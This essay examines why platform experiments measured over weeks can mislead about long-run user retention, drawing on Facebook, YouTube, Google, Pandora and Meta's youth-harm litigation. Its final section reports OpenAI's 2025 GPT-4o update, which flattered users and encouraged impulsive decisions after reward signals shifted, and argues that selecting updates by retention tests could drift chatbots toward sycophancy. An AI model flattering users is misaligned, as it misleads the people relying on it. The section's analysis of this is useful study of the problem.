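Sigerson and colleagues list three areas in which reversals are more common: the quality or relevance of content, heavy monetisation in games, and pricing.

The longest published case comes from Facebook. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, the terms in its ranking formula that push down content such as clickbait and pages built mainly to carry ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both, don't give the size of the eventual decline, so we can't tell how much the company would have lost by dropping the rules.

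YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook saw a similar pattern when it began sending some people only relevant notifications. They spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

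Bing ran a harsher experiment, deliberately giving some users worse search results. These users put more effort into rewording their queries to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often. Kohavi and colleagues had predicted this effect after the bug that raised Bing's queries and revenue, but couldn't measure it.

These four cases are good evidence for the first step of the argument for restraint. Users noticed poor quality and used the service less in response. A firm that judged the changes after two or three weeks would probably have kept the clickbait, the tabloid videos and the excess notifications. As with Linden's examples, though, some of the evidence comes from companies describing their own successes. The YouTube figures come from an executive's account in a book, and the notification figures come from Meta's own blog.

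Content quality probably causes reversals because poor content can attract many clicks. Many participants in the earlier workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that content with higher quality scores tended to have lower predicted engagement, and some found that this correlation was stronger for political and health content. A recommender that gets better at predicting which film someone will enjoy can improve both engagement and retention, but a team that changes the weight given to quality often has to trade some of one for the other.

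Early gains in games can reverse for a simpler reason. Pressing players to spend raises revenue until enough of them quit. In pricing, Airbnb found that the timing of bookings can make the results of a short test misleading. For example, a new pricing rule might persuade people to book earlier. The test would record the extra bookings but end before the date when hosts would have let the same nights at a higher price. Users are not necessarily worse off in this case, so not every reversal is a sign of exploitation.

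The overall rate of reversals therefore matters less than it seems to. Most of a platform's tests concern things like layout, loading speed or a slightly better prediction, which involve no trade-off between short-run and long-run gains. Reversals are concentrated in decisions about clickbait, notifications and charging people more, and these are the decisions the argument for restraint is about.

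### How much of the long run anyone has seen

Sigerson and colleagues report that typical tests last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most last two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, but large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, so the long ones are a tiny share. Booking.com runs 25,000 tests a year. If the effect of one change in a thousand later reversed, the company would have 25 reversals a year and would probably see almost none of them.

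Long-running tests are also an unusual sample. Teams normally stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important features. They are especially quick to stop tests that look bad, so companies have more long-run data on changes that started well than on changes that started badly and might have recovered, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did.

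Short tests also over-represent heavy users, since someone who opens an app once a month may not appear in a one-week test. Many long tests measure the effect of a series of changes rather than one fixed change, because a company that tests a redesigned app for a year will keep improving the new design during the test.

Most of the workshop's participants work for platforms that rely on short tests. They may still be right, and they have seen many unpublished results. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. The claim that reversals are rare is best treated as informed opinion, with direct support over two months and much less over two years.

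### How Google measured blindness to ads

If a search engine shows too many poor ads, people may learn to ignore ads, including good ones. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite, where good ads teach people to pay attention, ads sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they measured these effects in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

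If an experiment shows some users extra ads for several months, the difference between their clicks and everyone else's combines the immediate effect of having more ads on the page with the effect of what users have learned. The learned effect is usually much smaller, so even a seasonal change in the immediate effect can hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such changes statistically.

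They solved the problem by adding a period at the end of the test when both groups saw the same ads. Any difference in clicks during that period had to come from the users' earlier experience. But this method gave no results until the test ended, which could take months.

To follow the learning as it happened, they added another group. Each day they drew a new random sample of users, who saw the extra ads for that day only and the normal ads the rest of the time. On any given day, people in this group saw the same kind of page as people who had been seeing extra ads for months, so the difference between them showed what the second group had learned. (Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers.)

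Suppose that the normal page has one ad and the new version has 20% more ads. With invented click rates, the comparison might look like this:

| Group | Past months | Today | Clicks per 1,000 ads | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal ads | Normal ads | 20 | 20.0 |
| New sample each day | Normal ads | Extra ads | 18 | 21.6 |
| Same users throughout | Extra ads | Extra ads | 16 | 19.2 |

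If advertisers pay the same amount for each click, a short test shows an 8% gain in revenue, but this becomes a 4% loss once users have learned to ignore ads. That learning causes the fall from 18 to 16 clicks per 1,000 ads. Neither a short test nor a simple long one would have isolated this effect.

Hohnhold and colleagues report results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and the direction depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. The researchers then built a model that predicts these shifts from measures of ad quality available in a short test. They had few examples to work with, because each one required a study that typically lasted about three months. The model worked for many changes to the ads system, but they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to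 predict.

In 2011 Google used the results to make its ad auction take account of an ad's long-term effect on users when ranking ads. It also used them to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures, and an experiment on users cannot measure how advertisers respond. The abstract of their 2015 paper, *Focus on the Long-term* (Linden's later post has the same main title), suggests more cautiously that other websites could show fewer ads with a "neutral, or even positive" long-run effect on business.

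This is probably the best published example of a firm that discovered it was taking too much from its users and stopped. Google already had the data and the patience, but it needed a new kind of experiment to learn how much harm the ads were doing. That supports Linden's view that firms often exploit users out of ignorance. But Google cut only half the ads, and the study gives firms no reason to cut more than their own revenue justifies.

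### When more ads keep paying

The music service Pandora tested ads for longer than Google did, and its result gives much less support to the argument for restraint. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups that differed in how often ads interrupted the music and how many played each time. It kept each listener in the same group throughout and assigned new listeners in the same way.

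Pandora listeners who heard more ads listened less, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to settle. A 1% increase in ads per hour reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and about 0.07% by the end, so a one-month test would have found only a third of the true effect. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether, rather than listening for less time on the days they used Pandora.

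The final effect on listening was still very small. Listeners in the group with the most ads heard about 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 3.6 under Pandora's normal policy, and listened 2.9% less in the last month. Multiplying ads per hour by hours listened gives about 34% more ads in total. Annoyed listeners were also more likely to buy the ad-free subscription at $4.99 a month, so the company could earn money from some of the people the ads drove away.

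Goli and colleagues do not report Pandora's revenue, and their agreement with the company prevented them from discussing what it should do. Extra ads may sell for less, and Pandora often had no suitable ad for its existing slots. Even so, the extra ads would have increased revenue unless the price per ad fell by about a quarter or more. A manager who had seen only the one-month result would have underestimated the damage by a factor of three, but might still have made the most profitable choice.

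In terms of the repeat-sale condition, the share of business lost grew over time but remained small compared with the gain. Google's result may differ because people can easily ignore an ad on a page, which makes every other ad worth less. They can't ignore an audio ad as easily, so they have to put up with it, pay or leave.

A later Pandora experiment changed the ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) again found that listening took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in under six months. They also calculated that Pandora could earn more from subscriptions, without losing profit from ads, by varying the number of ads between listeners, though this might leave listeners worse off. Better knowledge of long-run effects helps the firm identify which listeners it can show more ads.

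LinkedIn used Google's method to study ads in its feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) compared versions with different minimum gaps between ads, each shown to about a million members. More ads brought in more revenue but led to fewer clicks per ad and less activity in the feed. Members learned to click less, but over three months this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the learned effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them, particularly among less active members, so the eventual effects may be larger.

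The longest comparison is at Facebook. Since 2013 it has assigned a random sample of new users, 0.5% of the total by 2022, to a version with almost no ads, without telling them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a given sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. The offer was real for some respondents, chosen at random, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

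The median user who saw no ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median user who saw ads wanted $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data make it unlikely that ads lower the median value by more than about $3 a month. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey, though this may be partly because some of them followed ads to other sites.

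On this evidence, Facebook's users hardly mind its ads, so the company would have little reason to remove them even if it planned far ahead. One could also argue that ordinary ads aren't exploitation, since some are useful. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 test on another search engine in which half of nearly three million users saw fewer ads at the top of their results for two months. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the users who saw more ads were more satisfied.

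The Facebook survey has important limits. It covered only people who were still active on Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. It compared the normal number of ads with almost none, so the result might be different at twice the normal number. Four of the seven researchers were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company, and another had worked there during the research. The study is also about ads, while most complaints about Facebook concern what it recommends.

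### Predicting the long run from the first week

Companies cannot wait two years before every launch, so they use short-run measurements, called surrogates, to predict long-run effects. A surrogate index combines several surrogates into one forecast. For example, an analyst might use data on people who joined last year to fit a formula that predicts activity at six months based on clicks, comments and visits in the first week. She then applies the formula to both groups in a new one-week test, and the difference between the groups' average forecasts is the predicted long-run effect.

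The prediction is right only if the change affects the long run entirely through the measured behaviour. The formula must also capture what that behaviour causes, because a correlation can be misleading. For example, Office 365 customers who saw more errors were less likely to cancel.

The simplest surrogate is the target itself measured over a shorter period, such as visits in the first two weeks as a guide to visits over two months. Zhang and colleagues used this kind in the Netflix comparison. Workshop participants said more complicated forecasts often do no better and are harder to explain to decision-makers. But some targets have no obvious short-run version. A one-week test cannot count monthly users, and a travel site's customers may book only once a year. Early revenue is also a poor guide to later revenue when a company earns it in ways that reduce engagement.

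A subscription service can see who has cancelled by the end of a test, but most changes affect cancellations too little to detect without a huge number of users. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) therefore combines the measured effect on the real target with the effect on a more sensitive measure, such as engagement, and gives the target more weight as the test gets larger. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) addresses the same problem and finds that the more sensitive a measure is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term target.

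The main case in Chou's simulations shows how reversals can be common yet hard to see. It assumes that the true effects of changes on the sensitive measure and on the target are normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of 0.8. About one change in five then moves the two in opposite directions, but most of those changes have tiny effects. The target falls in about 9% of cases when the effect on the sensitive measure is one standard deviation above zero, and in fewer than 0.5% when it is two. Chou chose the numbers to be realistic and did not take them from a particular company, but a similar pattern would explain why firms rarely see clear reversals.

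Short tests can be the better choice even for a company that wants long-run gains. Zhang and colleagues note that cutting tests from two months to two weeks would let Netflix run up to four times as many. Decisions made at two weeks catch 65% of the good changes, so about 1.5 times as many tests would find the same number. This calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the others and that their benefits add up. It also leaves out any harm that takes more than two months to appear.

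### How a surrogate gets the sign wrong

Suppose half of a news app's users are light users and half are heavy users. The company tries misleading headlines, which get everyone to click on two more articles a week but make some people lose trust and leave.

| Users | Clicks per week | Still active after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Light, honest headlines | 10 | 60% |
| Heavy, honest headlines | 30 | 90% |
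| Light, misleading headlines | 12 | 57% |
| Heavy, misleading headlines | 32 | 88% |

An analyst who has only the old data sees that retention is 30 percentage points higher among users who click 20 more times a week. She concludes that each extra weekly click raises retention by 1.5 points. A one-week test of the misleading headlines shows two extra clicks per user, so she predicts that retention will rise from 75% to 78%, but it falls to 72.5%.

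She might not find the mistake by checking her formula on the new data. Among people who see the misleading headlines, heavy users still click more and stay longer, and each extra click goes with about 1.55 points more retention. The correlation is as strong as before, even though the headlines that raised clicks also drove people away. A long experiment would reveal the problem, and a better surrogate might too, such as the share of articles that people close within a few seconds.

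When Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment in Pandora's experiment and used standard statistical methods on the same listeners, they often got the wrong size for an effect and sometimes the wrong sign. Those methods suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, whereas the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

Learning the formula from past experiments is safer, but chance differences between groups can still distort it. If one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic people, it will have more clicks in the first week and more active users six months later, even if the change did nothing. Across many tests with weak effects, these chance differences make clicks look like a good predictor of retention. Analysts can reduce the problem by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then comparing the short-run effect in one half with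 the long-run effect in the other.

Companies also need enough long experiments of the right kind, because a formula that works for ranking changes may fail for notification changes. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers checked a new measure against 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests the measure was meant for. Netflix then adopted the measure and had computed it for 257 tests by the time they wrote the paper. Many other companies have too few suitable long tests to do this.

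Even a surrogate with an excellent record can fail once a team has a reason to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues report an example from one participant, who called it "metric gaming". Suppose people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60, because both depend on whether they find the service useful. A team with a day-7 target can send everyone a notification that morning. More people open the app, but the service is no more useful than before, and those who came only because of the notification may be gone by day 60.

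Testing can have the same effect without anyone intending it, if the company keeps whatever scores best on day 7. A forecast that was accurate when the company adopted it can therefore get worse as the company optimises for it. The participants agreed that a company cannot validate a surrogate without running some long experiments, and a company that keeps changing its product will need new ones.

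## What platforms did when short-run and long-run aims conflicted

A company can learn that a profitable feature will drive users away later and still keep it. Its leaders may not believe the forecast, or they may believe it but need this quarter's revenue too badly to act on it. They may also have calculated, correctly, that the company earns more by keeping the feature. Better forecasting helps only when the company didn't know it would lose users.

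Most of the public evidence comes from YouTube and from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until 2021. Meta is a useful case because its founder controls most of the shareholder votes, so investor pressure should explain less about its decisions than about those of other companies.

### YouTube gives up clicks

Until 2012 YouTube recommended the videos that people were most likely to click. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails. That year YouTube began ranking videos mainly by how long people would watch them. When it announced the change, it admitted that the old policy had rewarded clicks over "the videos that actually kept viewers engaged".

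YouTube's clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run, according to the 2023 insider account of what platform leaders want. The account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many clicks YouTube lost or how long it waited for the benefit. The company stuck with the decision. Covington and colleagues, engineers who worked on the recommender, wrote in 2016 that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish.

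YouTube did accept a worse number in the short run for a better one later. Ignorance explains its earlier policy well, because the company had been counting the wrong thing. But it probably gave up little income, since a viewer who clicks on a video and closes it after five seconds brings in little advertising money.

Watch time is also still a measure of engagement. It penalises videos that disappoint people immediately, but not videos that hold them for an hour they later regret. Fourteen years after the change, YouTube was in court fighting claims that features such as autoplay keep young people watching compulsively. The case was about the design of the service, not the 2012 decision, but a company that judges its work by minutes watched has an obvious reason to like autoplay.

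### Facebook gives up minutes

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", which meant more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and publishers. He said he expected people to spend less time on the service as a result, an unusual announcement for a company that depends on advertising. The new ranking formula gave more weight to comments, replies and reshares.

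The insider account suggests why a patient firm might do this. When someone comments on a post, the service gets better for her friends, who then have more reason to return. An ordinary A/B test misses much of this benefit because many of the friends are in the other group. Platforms are therefore willing to accept slightly lower retention in a test if people interact more. Social networks also depend on a vast amount of unpaid work, since most people who post expect no money. Someone who spends an hour watching videos without posting or commenting earns Facebook some revenue that day but adds nothing for others to read later.

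So the 2018 change looks like an investment in Facebook's future supply of posts. It may also have been good for users, but Facebook could have made the change without caring about them.

In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new formula rewarded outrage, because angry people comment and share. The researchers also found that publishers and political parties were adapting what they posted. Facebook made some corrections for political and health posts, but the newspaper reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend them if that would substantially reduce the interactions he had set out to increase.

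The company may have made the original mistake because it didn't foresee the consequences. It is easy to predict how users will respond to a new ranking of existing posts, but much harder to predict what publishers will write once they understand it. Lack of foresight doesn't explain the later reluctance well, because by then the researchers had described the problem. Zuckerberg may have been protecting a target, or he may have judged that the angry posts did the company no harm. The second possibility is plausible because fiercely partisan posts often help retention.

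Facebook's own tests show that the effect of ranking on how much political content people saw changed between 2018 and 2020. In 2018, people with a roughly chronological feed had about 20% fewer of the interactions that the company was trying to raise and saw about 15% fewer political posts. In the 2020 test, a chronological feed instead increased the political share of what people saw on Facebook by about 15%. The first political measure is a count and the second a share, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the company may have changed its ranking enough in two years to reverse the effect, which would mean it could reduce political posts when it wanted to.

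### Why Facebook was slow to act on low-quality posts

Facebook's own tests showed that ranking clickbait lower usually improved long-run retention, so doing it should have been an easy decision for a firm that wanted to keep its users.

Yet low-quality posts remained common. In 2019, Jeff Allen found in internal analyses that troll farms ran a substantial share of Facebook's most popular pages and groups. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. After Facebook began publishing lists of its most-viewed posts in 2021, Allen analysed them for the Integrity Institute and found that 60% to 80% of the posts failed basic checks each quarter, for instance because the account was anonymous or the post wasn't original.

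The insider account gives two explanations. The first is that judging quality is technically harder than predicting clicks, which is a well-understood problem. The second is political. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for letting people decide which topics counted as "trending", the company shut down many projects that relied on human judgement. By 2020 it was telling news feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to talk only about what users preferred.

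Neither explanation involves greed for this quarter's revenue. In the political one, Facebook could foresee the benefit of the quality rules it had tested, but it feared long-run harm if politicians and users saw it as taking sides. A firm can therefore be slow to fix a problem because it is thinking about the long run. It is hard to say whether Facebook weighed the two risks correctly, because nobody can run an experiment to measure the effects of being accused of bias.

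The delay may have done more harm than the tests measured. According to one account, Facebook alienated good creators by letting copies of their work spread, and they moved to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Facebook then offered money to attract creators, but this often backfired because it drew people who cared mainly about the money. An experiment that changes the feed for 1% of users can't detect this loss of creators, because creators respond to the audience as a whole. This is one person's interpretation. Facebook's owner also owns Instagram, so it did not lose the creators who moved there.

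Platforms do sometimes spend more on moderating content than its effect on user retention would justify. By the same account, moderation often makes up around 5% of their total costs, although its effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less.

### Advertisements for scams

Fraudulent advertising is a harder test because the platform is paid at once and the harm falls on someone else, such as a user who pays the advertiser for goods that never arrive. In 2025 Reuters published a series of investigations into Meta's profits from ads for fraud and banned products, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026), a report on a later case.

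The threat of losing customers over scam ads is weak, because most people who see one ignore it and many victims blame the scammer rather than the platform. Software that screens advertisers more strictly will block more fraud, but it will also block more honest businesses.

Suppose stricter screening would cost a platform $100 million a year in lost advertising, while fraudulent ads cost it $30 million a year in expected fines and lost users. A company that maximises profit would keep the ads, however good its foresight. If higher fines raised the cost of fraudulent ads to $110 million a year, it would screen them, even if its foresight and its concern for users had not changed.

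Meta's revenue from such ads isn't enough to settle which explanation is right, because a platform can profit from fraud that it tried and failed to catch. The answer depends on whether managers knew of measures that would have stopped more of it, and why they turned those measures down.

### The trials over young users

Thousands of families, school districts and governments in the United States have sued social media companies for harming young people. The lawsuits mostly target features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

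The first jury verdict in Los Angeles came in March 2026. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, blamed YouTube and Instagram for contributing to her depression and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury decided that both companies were negligent and knew their platforms could harm minors but failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages for "malice, oppression or fraud". The jurors were not unanimous. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and that Meta appealed in July. YouTube appealed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta says that teenage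 mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app.

New Mexico sued Meta for misleading the public about safety. A jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs in *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm. In a passage that Hay and colleagues quote, he compared the company to a factory whose pollution burdens families, schools and hospitals beyond its walls.

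A large part of the problem with the argument for restraint is that some costs fall on people who aren't the company's customers. A school that hires another counsellor, for example, can't take its business away from Meta, because it was never a customer. Even a company that plans far ahead has no reason to count such costs until a court makes it pay them.

The largest case ended in a settlement with 47 states, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. Hunton, a law firm, reported in *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* that Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Several other cases were open or had recently closed by early November 2026:

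| Case | Result | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Meta to pay $4.2 million, YouTube $1.8 million | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico, young users | $942 million in total | Meta is contesting both awards |
| 47 states | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion from Meta | Settled; Florida refused to join and is pressing its own claims |
| Second Los Angeles trial | Private settlements by all four companies | Ended during jury selection, with no verdict |
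| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion penalty | Meta says it will appeal |

The last penalty was for what Meta told Facebook users about data privacy and hate speech, not for harm to children, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap was the last company to settle in the second Los Angeles trial, on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

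In Oakland, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public praise for "Take a Break", a feature meant to help people limit their use. An internal document put the share of teenagers using it at 1.8%, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation*. A firm that wanted to look restrained without reducing the time people spent on its app would choose an optional tool like this. A firm that sincerely wanted to help might also choose it if it didn't expect teenagers to ignore it, but it could no longer consider the tool a success after seeing the 1.8% figure.

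If these findings stand, Meta can't easily defend itself by saying it didn't know about the harm. But a company can foresee harm to teenagers without foreseeing a cost to itself. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, two years after the states sued, so if any users left over the harm, their leaving did the company little visible damage. Its managers may have judged their users correctly but misjudged the courts. For years they could reasonably have hoped that Section 230 would defeat such lawsuits.

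Nobody has ruled out pressure to deliver results as a factor. Béjar testified that Meta consistently put profit first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026), but that could describe either a team leader chasing her half-year target or a founder planning for decades.

### Why motives are hard to establish

Outsiders usually learn about such decisions when an employee leaks documents or a court forces a company to hand them over. Leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging documents, while companies publish the experiments in which they did the right thing and benefited. Companies that quietly rejected a harmful feature, or never studied the harm, seldom appear in these sources.

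A written warning is also less informative than it looks in hindsight. Suppose a company's staff write 200 warnings about new features, and ten prove right. Investigators will find the ten and ask why nobody listened. But managers at the time had to decide about all 200, and if they could not tell the good warnings from the bad, ignoring any one of them may have been reasonable. This excuse is weaker when an experiment supports the warning or several teams report the same problem.

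People also disagree about public evidence. After Google published a finding that it could halve the ads on its mobile search pages, one commentator took this as proof that even the leading advertising company had been damaging itself for years. A Google employee who worked on ads replied that the company had studied the effect since about 2007, and that mobile was still a small part of its traffic in 2013. He thought the research had mainly helped Google work out which ads to drop.

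Even a complete archive might mislead historians about a platform's motives. According to the insider account, platforms often push down posts that people share in certain patterns, because hateful or false posts tend to spread that way. Targeting the hateful posts directly would be more precise, but the companies don't want to be seen as judges of content, so they justify their rules by what users prefer or what keeps users coming back. A historian who found a memo about retention might conclude that the company cared only about retention, even if its managers had acted partly out of conscience and written down the reason that was easiest to defend.

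### How fines and damages change the calculation

When a firm exploits its users, it loses business, and an expected penalty adds to that loss. The firm discounts both for delay in the same way.

The delay matters a great deal. Suppose that a harmful feature earns a company an extra $1 billion a year, that there is an even chance of a $10 billion fine, and that the company drops the feature when the case ends, whatever the result. At a discount rate of 10% a year:

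| Case ends after | Extra profit, in today's money | Expected fine, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 5 years | $3.8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 8 years | $5.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

The same fine would deter the company if the courts acted quickly but not if they took five years. The states began investigating Meta in 2021 and settled in 2026. Delay weakens the effect on individual managers even more, because at the turnover rate Terry found among top executives, only about a third would still be in their jobs after eight years.

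Meta's settlement is large but affordable. The expected $12.2 billion averages 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue a year over ten years. Paid in equal yearly instalments and discounted at 10%, it is worth about $7.5 billion today, less than 4% of one year's revenue. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, calculates that even the maximum is 1.17% of Meta's market value. The features would not have had to contribute very much revenue to be profitable overall, but these figures don't prove that they were, because their actual contribution isn't public.

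Meta could have lost far more at trial. Per-violation penalties grow with the number of users, so they can hurt even a huge company. The states said they were seeking about $200 billion, while Meta put the figure at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Pathway's *Meta agrees to huge settlement in California court case* (2026). Even a 10% chance of losing $200 billion has an expected cost of $20 billion.

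Individual claims add to the risk. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites Bloomberg's count of about 9,800 pending cases against four companies and reports other settlements of $2 million to $2.5 million. If every case settled for $2 million, the companies would pay nearly $20 billion in total. But the early cases may not be typical, and about 2,000 of the plaintiffs are school districts, whose claims could be much larger.

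Investors may also react to more than the sum awarded. Meta's shares fell by more than 7% the day after the Los Angeles verdict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). Meta was worth over a trillion dollars, so the fall reduced its market value by more than $70 billion, while the award was $6 million. Other news may have contributed to the fall, but an executive who cares about the share price has a reason to take such cases seriously long before any fine is due.

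Courts can also restrict the product directly. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Unlike "Take a Break", these limits apply without teenagers having to opt in. Minors can also choose a feed that isn't personalised. Given how much less people used chronological feeds in Facebook's own tests, that option could reduce the time minors spend on Meta's platforms if many choose it.

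The settlement also deals with rivals, which could otherwise gain the hours that Meta gives up. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour, the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta owes roughly $5 billion more. Meta therefore has a financial reason to hope that they refuse, although it would face less competition for teenagers' time if they agreed.

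Legal penalties protect users only from harms that the law recognises. In New Mexico, Biedscheid ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use but said that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from changing Meta's algorithm or restraining infinite scroll, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Penalties can also discourage research. Meta's internal research helped the states argue that the company knew about the harm, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to study its users' welfare less. That would make it worse at foreseeing the damage that, according to the argument for restraint, it would avoid.

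## What chatbot companies have done

A chatbot company shapes every sentence its chatbot writes, whereas a social network chooses among posts other people have written. If the company trains the chatbot on users' approval, and people enjoy hearing that they are right, the chatbot will end up agreeing with them too readily. This sycophancy pleases users now but may lead them to trust the company less later.

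### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It explained the mistake briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

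OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

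OpenAI did not disclose the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 4 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. At 60%, with the same scores, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence against the favourable results, and it released the model. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the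 earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Ignorance explains only part of this. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, but nobody at the company had a measurement that could outweigh a good A/B test. Leaders of social networks were in much the same position when they asked for firm proof of long-run benefits before giving up a visible short-run gain.

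The correction can't have been a response to lost customers, because three days is too short to measure retention over months. By then, people were mocking the model on social media. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, Goedecke suspects that they objected because the flattery was clumsy, and that typical users may have enjoyed it more than the software developers who complained. If he is right, a company could satisfy its critics by flattering people less obviously.

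OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The last promise directly addresses the April mistake. The promise about satisfaction is harder to keep, since OpenAI needs a surrogate that it can measure before a launch. Long-term satisfaction also may not rule out sycophancy, because someone who has used a flattering chatbot for a year may be very satisfied with it.

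### Selecting models by A/B test

OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal on purpose, but a company could get a similar result without training on users' reactions. It could test each update on a sample of users and launch only the updates that keep people coming back. An update could pass by making the chatbot more useful, which is hard, or by making it more agreeable, less willing to admit ignorance or quicker to suggest another question. Over many updates, the tests would select for whatever keeps users, even if nobody at the company wanted a flattering chatbot.

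Suppose a company tests 100 updates, half of which make its chatbot slightly more flattering and half slightly less. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second pass, the company launches 30 updates that increase flattery and 20 that reduce it, which leaves the chatbot ten small steps more flattering.

The writer who made this argument in late 2025 doubted that the effect it describes had mattered much so far. A test that only decides whether to launch a change supplies one bit of information. The writer had noticed five announced changes to ChatGPT in one month, a rate that would supply about 60 bits a year. By comparison, reinforcement learning can score many thousands of responses in one training run. The argument also assumes that companies mainly test for retention. OpenAI lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among its measures, but doesn't say how much each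 one counts.

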